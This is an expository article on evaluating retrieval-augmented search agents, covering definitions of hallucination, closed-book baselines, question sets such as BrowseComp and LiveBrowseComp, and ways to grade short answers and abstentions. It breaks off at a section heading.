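# Retrieval-augmented agents: measuring hallucination, reliance on search and answer correctness

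## Answering from memory and from search

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that can look things up before it answers. Language models learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and in the process they store many facts about the world. An agent with a search tool can therefore answer from the facts it stored in training or from the pages a search engine returns, and either can be wrong. The answer usually looks much the same whichever source it came from, so measuring such an agent takes more than counting right answers.

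### What a model can answer unaided

Training sets a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. A model's parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it can state from those weights alone. A closed-book answer is one the model gives from memory, without any tools or documents.

A model's memory ends at its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for invented answers, gives the example of a model with a cutoff of September 2023. When a user asks it in December 2024 which Summer Olympics was the latest, it answers Tokyo, although the Paris games took place that summer.

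Models' memory is also poor on facts that seldom appear in the training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Nobody can work out a birthday from general principles, so a model has either learned the date or has to guess. Kalai and colleagues show that, after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. The share seen once is a classical estimate of the share not seen at all. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not apply to a model that always replies "I don't know", but such a model is useless.

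### Retrieval-augmented generation

The obvious remedy is to give the model the relevant page. This method, usually called RAG, takes its name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The paper's system works in five steps.

1. Index. The system cuts a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and a neural network turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
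2. Query. A second network turns the user's question into a vector of the same kind.
3. Retrieve. The system multiplies the question's vector with those of the chunks and keeps the *k* chunks that score highest, with *k* at 5 or 10 during training.
4. Insert. It joins each of these chunks to the question.
5. Generate. A language model writes the answer with the chunk in view.

Since the right chunk is uncertain, the system averages over the candidates. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and retrieved chunks *z*,

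p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

Suppose the retriever gives two chunks the weights 0.7 and 0.3, and the model would answer "Lima" with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second. The overall probability of "Lima" is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Most later systems skip the averaging and paste all the chunks into a single prompt.

On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the system answered 44.5% correctly with a generator of 400 million weights, while a closed-book model with 11 billion weights reached 34.5%. Small models gain the most from retrieval, and *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reports significant improvements for them on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Retrieval requires storage and adds computation to every question, so *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) tries to train retrieved knowledge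 back into a memory that needs no search.

Lewis and colleagues also ran an early test of where the answers came from. They asked the same model about 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a Wikipedia index from each date. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The model's weights had not changed, so the difference came from the documents.

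### Search agents

A plain RAG system searches once for every question, before the model writes anything. A search agent is a model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the loop that many agents still follow, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action such as a tool call, and reads the result. Its Wikipedia tool had three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" submitted the answer.

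A model might be asked how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out. It first writes that it needs a birth date and a release date, then searches for Harrison. The tool return, which is the text the tool hands back, gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and names the album, *Wonderwall Music*, but in this example omits the release date. The surrounding program appends this text to the context, the running record that the model reads before each step. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes this process for a recent agent. In its next thought, the model notes that the release date is missing, and it searches for the album. This search returns November 1968, so the model subtracts and answers 25. If it had remembered both dates, it could have answered without searching. If the second search had returned the wrong year, the answer would have been wrong even though the model subtracted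 correctly.

Searching doesn't always improve answers. Yao and colleagues compared the search agent with step-by-step reasoning from memory, using PaLM-540B, a large model at the time. The agent did better at checking claims against Wikipedia (60.9% against 56.3%) and slightly worse on questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages (27.4% against 29.4%). They then read 50 failed runs of each method on the second task. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of the agent's, but 23% of the agent's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Combining the two methods worked best on both tasks. For the multi-passage questions, the best rule was to start with the agent and fall back on memory if it had not finished within seven steps. For claim checking, it was to start from memory and search only when no answer appeared in at least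 half of the model's repeated attempts.

### True, grounded, withheld

An answer is true if it matches the world. It is grounded if the cited or supplied source supports it, whether or not the source is right. Sometimes the proper response is to abstain, which means withholding a definite answer, for instance by replying "I don't know."

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a test for grounding. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must also make sense on its own, so "He was 25 years old" fails because it doesn't say who or when. "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out" passes if the passage gives his date of birth and the album's release date. The test doesn't measure the quality of the source, so a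 false statement can be attributable to a passage that contains errors. With the swapped index, for example, a model that takes a president's name from a 2016 page gives a grounded answer that is false in 2018 if that president has since left office.

A model can also give a correct answer that its source doesn't support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a model that correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016, though the news article it was summarising didn't give that date. Lewis and colleagues found the same thing in question answering: when no retrieved document contained the answer, their system was still right 11.8% of the time. In the summaries, however, over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong, so missing support was a good sign of error in 2020. It is probably a weaker sign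 for models that remember more, since the summarisers with broader prior training already had the highest share of true additions.

Bang and colleagues illustrate abstention with a request to describe Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong. The correct response is that the store does not exist or that the model has no information about it, but the response in their example praises the store's collection of novels. Many grading schemes give no credit for abstaining and so reward guessing.

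### Two uses of "hallucination"

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for both false answers and ungrounded ones, largely for historical reasons. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the term entered the field through machine translation and then summarisation, where there is always a source text to compare with. Maynez and colleagues therefore counted any span that the document did not support as a hallucination. Under that definition a hallucination can be true, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that "factual hallucinations" might improve a summary.

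Later, people began asking models questions without attaching a document, and answers were judged against facts about the world instead of a source text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a dictionary definition of hallucination, a "plausible but false or misleading response", that doesn't mention a source text. Kalai and colleagues also define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but note that another common definition is output grounded in neither the training data nor the prompt. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes both errors about the world and departures from the source, as subtypes called "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucination. Bang and colleagues object to combining the two. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with the input or the training data, and treat falsity as a separate problem.

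A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the study used, because the same answer can count as a hallucination under one and not under another. The Tokyo answer is a hallucination for Kalai and colleagues because it is false, but not for Bang and colleagues, because it agrees with the model's training data. The correct answer "2016" is a hallucination for Maynez and colleagues because it came from outside the document, but not for Kalai and colleagues, because it is true. The standard division into *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations has also shifted. Maynez and colleagues call "2016" extrinsic because of its outside source. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) class whatever the supplied context fails to support as intrinsic, and keep "extrinsic" for claims without support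 in what the model should have learned in training.

Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation state what it treats as the truth, what part of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Their example is a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the standard is the passage, but not if it is the real world. The scheme also covers actions, so an agent that tries to click a "Submit" button absent from the page has hallucinated. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the chosen standard makes it false, and claims that the standard leaves open are labeled "unknown".

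### Four cases

To judge how an agent reached an answer, an evaluator needs to know what information the agent had, as well as whether the answer is true and grounded. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions by whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages contain it.

| | Good evidence: the passages contain the answer | Bad evidence: the passages lack the answer or mislead |
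|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | Answer; memory and evidence agree | Answer from memory and disregard the passages |
| **The model does not know the answer** | Answer from the passages | Abstain, after searching again if the agent can |

Sun and colleagues sample several closed-book answers to each question and count the question as known to the model if the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold. A model's baseline-correct questions are those it answers correctly closed-book. Another language model, GPT-4o, judges whether the passages contain or directly imply the answer.

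Which cell a question falls into depends as much on the model and the search engine as on the question. Of 3,610 test items from Natural Questions, LLaMA-2-7B could answer 244 from memory, and search returned good passages for 204 of those. Of the other 3,366, 2,125 had good passages, and abstention was right for the remaining 1,241. Llama-3-8B could answer 564 questions from memory. The sorting is also coarse, because one good passage is enough for the evidence to count as "good", even if the passage next to it contradicts it.

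Two of the prescriptions are open to dispute. In the bottom right cell, Sun and colleagues train the model to reject even the correct answer, as does *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a later method built on the same four cases. They reason that an unsupported correct guess is luck, and that rewarding it teaches the model to speculate. Under a plain accuracy score, the same guess would count as a success. The prescription for the top right cell puts truth ahead of grounding. In their RAG example, Liu and colleagues let documents override memory, and under that rule a true answer that contradicts a mistaken document would be a hallucination. An evaluator has to decide which takes priority before scoring, and a service that must cite a source for every statement might reasonably prefer abstention in the top right cell.

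An agent relies too much on tools in the top row when it searches for what it already knows or drops a correct answer because a bad source contradicts it. The override rate measures the second failure. An agent relies too much on memory in the bottom row when it answers without searching or keeps a wrong belief after seeing the correct answer. In the bottom right cell, an agent can fail by inventing an answer or by copying one from a misleading page.

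The same model can call tools when it doesn't need them and fail to call them when it does. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested models on mathematics problems with optional tools. With tools, Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on problems it usually solved without them, and rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on problems it usually failed. Part of each change may come from how the problems were sorted, since a problem solved by luck is counted as easy. Sorting is a less likely explanation for the pattern of tool calls. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem on those it had solved in more than 90% of 1,024 attempts without tools, and often made none on those it had solved in fewer than 20%.

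## Choosing questions that show what the agent found and what it already knew

A search agent that answers correctly may have known the answer before its first search, or guessed it from clues in the question, and used the web only to confirm it. BrowseComp, a widely used set of 1,266 questions from 2025, asks for facts that are hard to find but easy to check. One question describes an institution through obscure details, such as a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, and asks for its name. A model may not need to search if the institution appeared in its training data.

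*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) ran six models on BrowseComp with and without tools, and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.8%. Without tools, MiniMax solved 44.5% and DeepSeek solved 20.4%. Tools therefore added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek, even though their scores with tools were only 3.2 points apart.

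### The closed-book baseline

To separate memory from search, an evaluator needs a closed-book baseline, which is the same model's score on the same questions without search. As Sun and colleagues did when sorting questions, the evaluator asks each question several times and decides in advance how many correct attempts count as knowing the answer, for instance two out of three.

The choice between pass@4 and avg@4 matters a great deal. Pass@4 counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct, while avg@4 is the average accuracy over four runs. Suppose model A always answers the same quarter of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, while model B has a 25% chance of answering any question correctly on each independent attempt. Both models have an expected avg@4 of 25%, but the expected pass@4 is 25% for model A and about 68% (1 − 0.75⁴) for model B.

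| Measure | Formula for one question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| avg@4 | p | 25% | 25% |
| pass@4 | 1 − (1 − p)⁴ | 25% | 68% |
| Two of three correct | 3p²(1 − p) + p³ | 25% | 16% |

The gap is large in practice too. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 5.4% of their hardest questions in a single attempt, but 16.2% when one correct answer in five attempts was enough.

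Pass@4, which counts a question as correct if any of four attempts is right, suits an evaluator who wants to discard every question that a model might answer from memory. A stricter rule is better for choosing baseline-correct questions, which test whether a false source can displace what the model remembers, because one correct answer in four may be a lucky guess. The wording of the prompt also affects the score, since a model that may say "I don't know" will usually score lower than one that has to guess.

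Each model needs its own baseline. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), DeepSeek matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of 3,869 questions without retrieval, and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The study therefore had Qwen write the final answers, so that the model's own knowledge would hide less of the difference between good and bad searching. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) screened 830 BrowseComp questions separately for each of four models and kept those that the model answered wrongly, which left between 285 and 542 questions per model.

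A model can answer a closed-book question correctly by inference, without having memorised the fact. In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used by drug smugglers, an event that happened after the models' training data ended. Many leading models correctly named the CIA, probably because of its long history of covert operations abroad. Such inferences cause the same problem as memory when evaluating search, because the agent can answer correctly without finding anything.

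Contamination is the leaking of test questions or answers into places where a model can learn or find them, and the closed-book baseline also misses one form of it. Answers in the training data tend to raise the closed-book score, but if the answers are on the web, the score may stay low while the agent finds the answer key through search. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, cite a report by Anthropic that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. Pham and colleagues warn that they cannot stop agents from reaching the published copy of their questions. An evaluator who uses a public set on the live web therefore has to check which pages the agent opened.

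### Three diagnostics

Fan and colleagues argue that search agents often use the web to verify answers they already have, and call this *intrinsic knowledge dependence*. They support the claim with three diagnostics.

The closed-book diagnostic covered BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) and GAIA (tasks for general assistants). Across six models and these four benchmarks, pass@4 without tools ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added only 5.8 to 9.0 points for three of the models, so a high score there is weak evidence of search ability.

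For the evidence-blocking diagnostic, Fan and colleagues needed to know which pages support each answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had already paired 830 of the BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of documents and labelled the supporting ones. Fan and colleagues removed the supporting documents from the search index and left the irrelevant pages and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help. The agents could search as usual but could not find support for the right answer. Average pass@4 was 26.1% closed-book and 6.2% with blocked search, and all six models did worse with the search tool.

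The last diagnostic traced the origin of each query. A query counted as model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% late in the runs. The researchers also measured how often models used the supporting evidence their searches returned, counting it as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. Usage ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

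The figures on queries and evidence are harder to interpret than the closed-book scores. A question made of obscure clues often forces an agent to propose candidate answers before it can check them, so a query about a remembered candidate may be a sensible search. A page may also support a clue the agent has already settled, so the agent has little reason to mention that clue again.

### Dependence on memory, or abandoned memories?

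The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% seems to come less from intrinsic knowledge dependence than from agents dropping correct answers when their searches found no support. Removing documents from an index leaves the model's memory intact, so an agent that relied on memory to the end would still have scored about 26%. Instead, the agents failed on at least three quarters of the questions they had solved without tools. Fan and colleagues themselves write that searches that find no support can pull agents away from correct answers. An agent may well take its first guess from memory and then trust that guess too little.

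Pham and colleagues found a similar loss in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that read Google results pasted into its prompt. On 254 questions chosen for their poor search results, its accuracy fell from 22.4% without the results to 11.0% with them. The drop was largest on facts that never change, where the model did best from memory, and accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. On questions about 2025, accuracy rose from 0% to 5.4%.

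Different instructions may explain part of the fall in Fan and colleagues' experiment. In the closed-book prompt, they told the model to make its "best educated guess" when uncertain, while in the default search prompt they told it to avoid "unsupported speculation". An agent that found nothing and said so would have scored zero despite following its instructions. Luck also raises the closed-book figure, because a model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt has a 34% chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts.

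Models vary widely in how often they abstain when the passages they are given lack the answer. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models on-topic passages of this kind, using questions that each model had got wrong closed-book. Gemma abstained 57.8% of the time with the passages and 8.5% without them, and Qwen3.5 abstained 41.8% and 2.0% of the time. The passages made little difference for gpt-oss (31.9% with them, 29.0% without), and Nemotron almost never abstained in either condition. The comparison is slightly uneven because the conversation in the runs without passages always included the model's earlier wrong answer.

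A cleaner test would give the same instructions about guessing in both conditions, use only questions that the model reliably answers closed-book, and count wrong answers separately from withheld ones. Without these controls, the blocked-search result shows that agents answer fewer questions correctly when they search and don't find the answer, but it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from misleading pages and how much from caution.

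### Questions about the last 90 days

The closed-book scores alone are a good reason to look for questions that an agent cannot answer from memory. Fan and colleagues built a set of 335 such questions, called LiveBrowseComp, from events recorded in six public databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They kept events from the previous 90 days that had attracted little attention and whose details would not change. For films, little attention meant few votes and no box-office revenue.

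Annotators then wrote questions that take several steps to answer and include at least one clue from the 90-day window. One question describes a film by two production companies, one named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The film is about diaspora and the search for home, and its director also plays the lead. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

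Each question had to pass three checks, with three people on each check and a fourth to review their work.

- **Correctness and uniqueness.** Verifiers followed the chain of evidence page by page. They also collected answers from four models, with eight attempts each, and dropped the question if any alternative answer met all its conditions.
- **Difficulty.** Three people tried to answer the question by web search, and it was out if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.
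- **Dependence on recent facts.** Verifiers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they could replace them all.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, avg@4 for the eleven models ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT 5.4. The same models scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. The table gives results for the six models also used in the blocked-search experiment.

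| Model | Closed-book, pass@4 | Evidence blocked, pass@4 | BrowseComp with search, avg@4 | LiveBrowseComp with search, avg@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 |

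To test whether the recent questions were harder, Fan and colleagues recruited new annotators to answer questions from both sets, who worked for at least two hours before giving up. The annotators solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, in similar times. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people, but weaker evidence that they are equally hard for agents, which all used a single search service that may cover new and obscure pages less well.

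Losing the ability to answer from memory probably explains much of the drop, but not all of it. If it were the only cause, scores should have fallen furthest for the models with the highest closed-book scores. MiniMax's closed-book score was almost twice GLM 5.1's, yet it lost slightly less when the questions changed (32.4 points against 34.1). The comparison is rough because pass@4 may exaggerate how much MiniMax can reliably recall.

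The rankings also changed, though less than the paper's emphasis suggests. BrowseComp's rank correlation was 0.87 with its Chinese counterpart and 0.74 with LiveBrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 moved the most, from last of eleven on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The other ten models rank in nearly the same order on both sets, with a correlation of about 0.92 calculated from the published scores. BrowseComp is therefore still a fair way to rank models by search ability, although its scores are a poor measure of that ability.

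These questions also protect against answers from memory only for a limited time. A model whose training data runs past spring 2026 may have learned some of the facts, so every new model needs its own closed-book test.

### Sets that are refreshed

Hand-written questions are expensive to replace, so several groups have tried to automate the work. For LiveNewsBench, Zhang and colleagues group news articles by event and have GPT-5.1 write a question that requires more than one article, along with its answer. GPT-5.1 then answers the question again from the same articles, and they keep the question-answer pair only if the two answers agree. Each release costs about $700 to build, and the group has promised one every quarter. A human checker rejected about 15% of the pairs that passed the automatic checks, so the main results use a subset of 200 pairs that a person verified.

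Questions with changing answers are a weaker safeguard against answering from memory than new questions. FreshQA, an older set, keeps its questions and updates the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, without internet access, correctly answered 74.3% of FreshQA overall and 46.8% of the questions whose answers change quickly. It scored 20.5% on the verified LiveNewsBench questions. Across nine models, closed-book accuracy on LiveNewsBench ranged from 3.5% to 21.5%, so memory and inference help less on this set but still help.

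EvoBrowseComp, which Wang and colleagues built in June 2026, is closer to BrowseComp in difficulty. It has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. To build them, a group of agents searches the web for facts from 2026, checks their credibility, removes older facts that are too well known and looks for shortcuts in the reasoning. The final answer has to rest on a recent fact. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% in English with tools and 9.0% without them. Human solvers answered 22% of a sample within two hours per question. People also checked 400 of the question-answer pairs against their evidence, and 87.8% passed every test, so about 12% of the set may be flawed. Wang and colleagues plan to update the set yearly and remove questions that most leading models can answer without tools.

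Search scores on both sets depend heavily on the tools and limits a model is given. On LiveNewsBench, GPT-5.2 scored 74.0% with the researchers' own search tools and 90.0% with OpenAI's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82.0% with the researchers' tools to 40.0% with Anthropic's. Kimi K2 Thinking got the format of its tool calls wrong in 44% of the samples. On EvoBrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% in English at high reasoning effort and 16.5% at maximum effort, where three quarters of its runs exceeded the limit of 40 tool calls. Evaluators who compare models therefore have to report the tools, the limits and the share of runs that reached those limits.

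A third design uses facts that have changed, so that each question has an outdated answer and a current one. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training cutoffs. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna still answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. With search, accuracy across seven model configurations ranged from 85.8% to 95.4%, excluding abstentions.

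Knowing the outdated value makes it easy to recognise an outdated answer, but not to tell whether it came from the agent's memory or from an old page. Asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, the agent searched once, opened no page and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The agent may have relied on its memory or on the outdated article it cited from PayPal's own site.

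### A fixed collection of documents

On the live web, a better score can come from a better model, a better search engine or a page that appeared last week. BrowseComp-Plus removes the last two causes by giving every agent the same 100,195 documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it find supporting pages. Human annotators then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, which support some part of the reasoning, and 76 hard negatives. An average of 2.9 of the evidence documents are "gold" documents, which contain the answer.

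With the documents fixed, the evaluator can measure the effect of changing the search engine. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, and 70.1% with a neural retriever, which compares vectors as in RAG. It also made slightly fewer searches with the neural retriever. The evaluator can also skip the search. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with BM25 and 35.4% with the neural retriever, but 93.5% when given all the supporting documents. Most of its failures on this set therefore came from not finding the evidence rather than from misreading it.

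A fixed collection of 100,000 documents is a tiny part of the web, so searching it is less realistic. When Chen, Ma and colleagues added more than nine million pages, the ranking of the systems did not change in any important way, but they tested only two fairly weak agents. *CORE* (2026) also tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions adapted to a general web collection of 553 million documents, and on 232 questions with evidence from Wikipedia. BrowseComp-Plus reuses questions from BrowseComp, so agents may still answer from memory, and it needs a closed-book baseline as much as the original does.

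### Invented worlds

A model cannot have memorised invented facts. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mind-ParaWorld, a set of 1,608 questions about imaginary future events that involve real people, clubs and companies. One question is whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund, both football clubs, got more playing time from young players it signed from the other between 2026 and 2028. A language model invented the facts needed for the answer, including two transfers and the minutes played, which were 1,830 for Dortmund and 540 for Manchester United, so the correct answer is Dortmund.

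Another language model plays the search engine. It returns four news snippets for each query, and reveals a fact only if the query asks for one attribute of one person or thing. Since the evaluator knows every fact that the answer requires, two further measurements are possible:

fact coverage = different required facts found / all required facts

hit rate = queries that returned a required fact / all queries

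If an agent makes ten queries and three of them each find a different one of the seven facts, its coverage is 43% (3/7) and its hit rate is 30% (3/10).

Models scored between 67% and 91% when they were given all the facts. When they had to search, the best model, MindWatcher 32B, scored 38.6% and GPT-5 scored 33.2%. This suggests that the main difficulty was collecting facts. Some of the difference comes from the simulated search engine, which returns noise for broad queries where a real one might have helped. With advice and examples on how to phrase queries, MindWatcher reached 47.5%.

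An agent can't answer questions about invented facts from memory, but it can still guess. The football question has only two likely answers, so a random guess between them would be right half the time. GPT-5's results also suggest guessing. Its average fact coverage was 19.2%, so it can have found all the facts for at most 19.2% of the questions, but it answered 33.2% correctly. It therefore answered at least 14% of the questions correctly without full evidence. Chen, Shen and colleagues do not report a closed-book score, which would have shown how often guessing alone gives the right answer.

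### Conflicting and unhelpful results

While all these sets mainly test whether an agent can find good evidence, SealQA tests what it does with bad evidence that occurs naturally on the web. Pham and colleagues wrote questions for which a search engine returns contradictory answers or no correct ones. The hardest part, Seal-0, has 111 questions that several models, including GPT-4.1, got wrong in all 10 to 15 attempts. Seal-Hard, the source of the DeepSeek-R1 result, adds other difficult questions to these for a total of 254.

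GPT-5 at high effort scored 15.3% on Seal-0 without search and 43.2% with it. Near-zero scores for GPT-4.1 and the other models used to select the questions carry little information, because the researchers chose the questions to make those models fail. Bad search results are only part of the difficulty, since GPT-4.1 answered only 48.0% of Seal-Hard correctly even when it received just the pages with the right answer. Memory also matters, since Zhang and colleagues later measured 46.5% on Seal-Hard for Gemini 3 Pro without internet access.

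No single question set controls for everything, so the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Two methods have narrower uses. Unanswerable questions test whether an agent stops searching when it should, and planted false evidence tests whether a false source can make the agent abandon a correct answer.

| Question type | Purpose | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions on the live web (BrowseComp) | Compare complete systems on hard searches | Memory, leaked answers and changes in the web |
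| Recent, obscure facts (LiveBrowseComp) | Measure search where memory is of little use | The search engine, and the memory of models trained later |
| Regularly refreshed questions (LiveNewsBench, EvoBrowseComp) | Track search ability as new models appear | Correct inferences and errors in machine-written questions |
| Facts with an outdated and a current value | See whether an agent replaces old information | Whether an outdated answer came from memory or from an old page |
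| Fixed document collection (BrowseComp-Plus) | Separate the agent from its search engine, or add and remove evidence | Memory |
| Invented future worlds (Mind-ParaWorld) | Measure how many of the required facts an agent collects | Guessing, and differences from real search engines |
| Conflicting or unhelpful results (SealQA) | Test how an agent handles bad evidence from the real web | Memory, and selection against particular models |

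## Grading short answers as right, wrong or withheld

After choosing the questions, the evaluator has to compare each answer with a reference answer. Even when a question has one short answer, a model can phrase it correctly in many ways. The evaluator must also decide how to score "I don't know", and that decision can reverse the ranking of two models. Longer answers contain many claims, which the evaluator must check one by one.

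### Comparing an answer with the reference

Exact match is the simplest method. A program puts the model's answer and the reference answer in lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and gives a point only if the two are then identical. If the question is when George Harrison's *Wonderwall Music* came out in Britain and the reference answer is "1 November 1968", then "On 1 November 1968" scores zero because of the extra word. The exact-match scores quoted earlier for DeepSeek and Qwen in *Think Big, Search Small* are therefore probably lower than the models' true accuracy.

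Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

The wrong answer "1 November 1986" shares two words with the reference and scores 4/6, or 67%. The right answer "It came out on the first of November 1968" also shares two words but scores 4/11, or 36%, because it has eight words after the program removes "the".

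An LLM judge reads the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. It can handle rephrasing, but Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders occasionally accept a wrong answer that sounds convincing.

| Method | Example of an answer it can misgrade | True grade | Grade given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "On 1 November 1968" | Right | Wrong |
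| Word-overlap F1 | "1 November 1986" | Wrong | 67% |
| LLM judge | Several accurate sentences about the album, with the year given as 1986 | Wrong | Possibly right |

No grading method can fix a faulty question. The album came out a month later in the United States, so if the question didn't say "in Britain", the US release date would also be correct but would be marked wrong.

To find out how far to trust a judge, the evaluator can grade a few hundred answers by hand and count the judge's mistakes. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones, a model with a true accuracy of 60% will appear to score 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 60.8%. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. On hard questions they don't, and a model with a true accuracy of 10% will appear to score 14.3%. The evaluator can work backwards from the measured score:

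true accuracy = (measured accuracy − false acceptances) / (1 − false acceptances − false rejections).

For the second model, this gives (0.143 − 0.05) / 0.93 = 10%. The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every model, so hand-grading some answers from each is safest.

### Three grades instead of two

Two-way grading marks each answer as right or not right, so "I don't know" counts the same as a made-up answer. Three-way grading counts withheld answers separately. The best-known example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. An LLM judge marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

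Grading withheld answers separately from wrong ones can reveal a large difference between models with similar accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the safety and performance report published with the model in August 2025, gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's smaller models without web access. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, answering 24% of questions correctly compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75% wrongly and withheld an answer on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and withheld an answer on 52%.

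SimpleQA also has a summary figure, an F-score that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions attempted. If *c* is the share correct and *a* the share attempted, the harmonic mean of *c* and *c*/*a* is

F = 2c / (1 + a).

This gives 24% for o4-mini and 30% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so the newer model scores higher. But the F-score still rewards a good deal of guessing. Answering one more question raises *a*, and also raises *c* if the answer is right. On average, F rises if the answer's chance of being right is more than *c*/(1 + *a*), which is half of F. A model with an F-score of 30% therefore gains from any guess that is more than 15% likely to be right.

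### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

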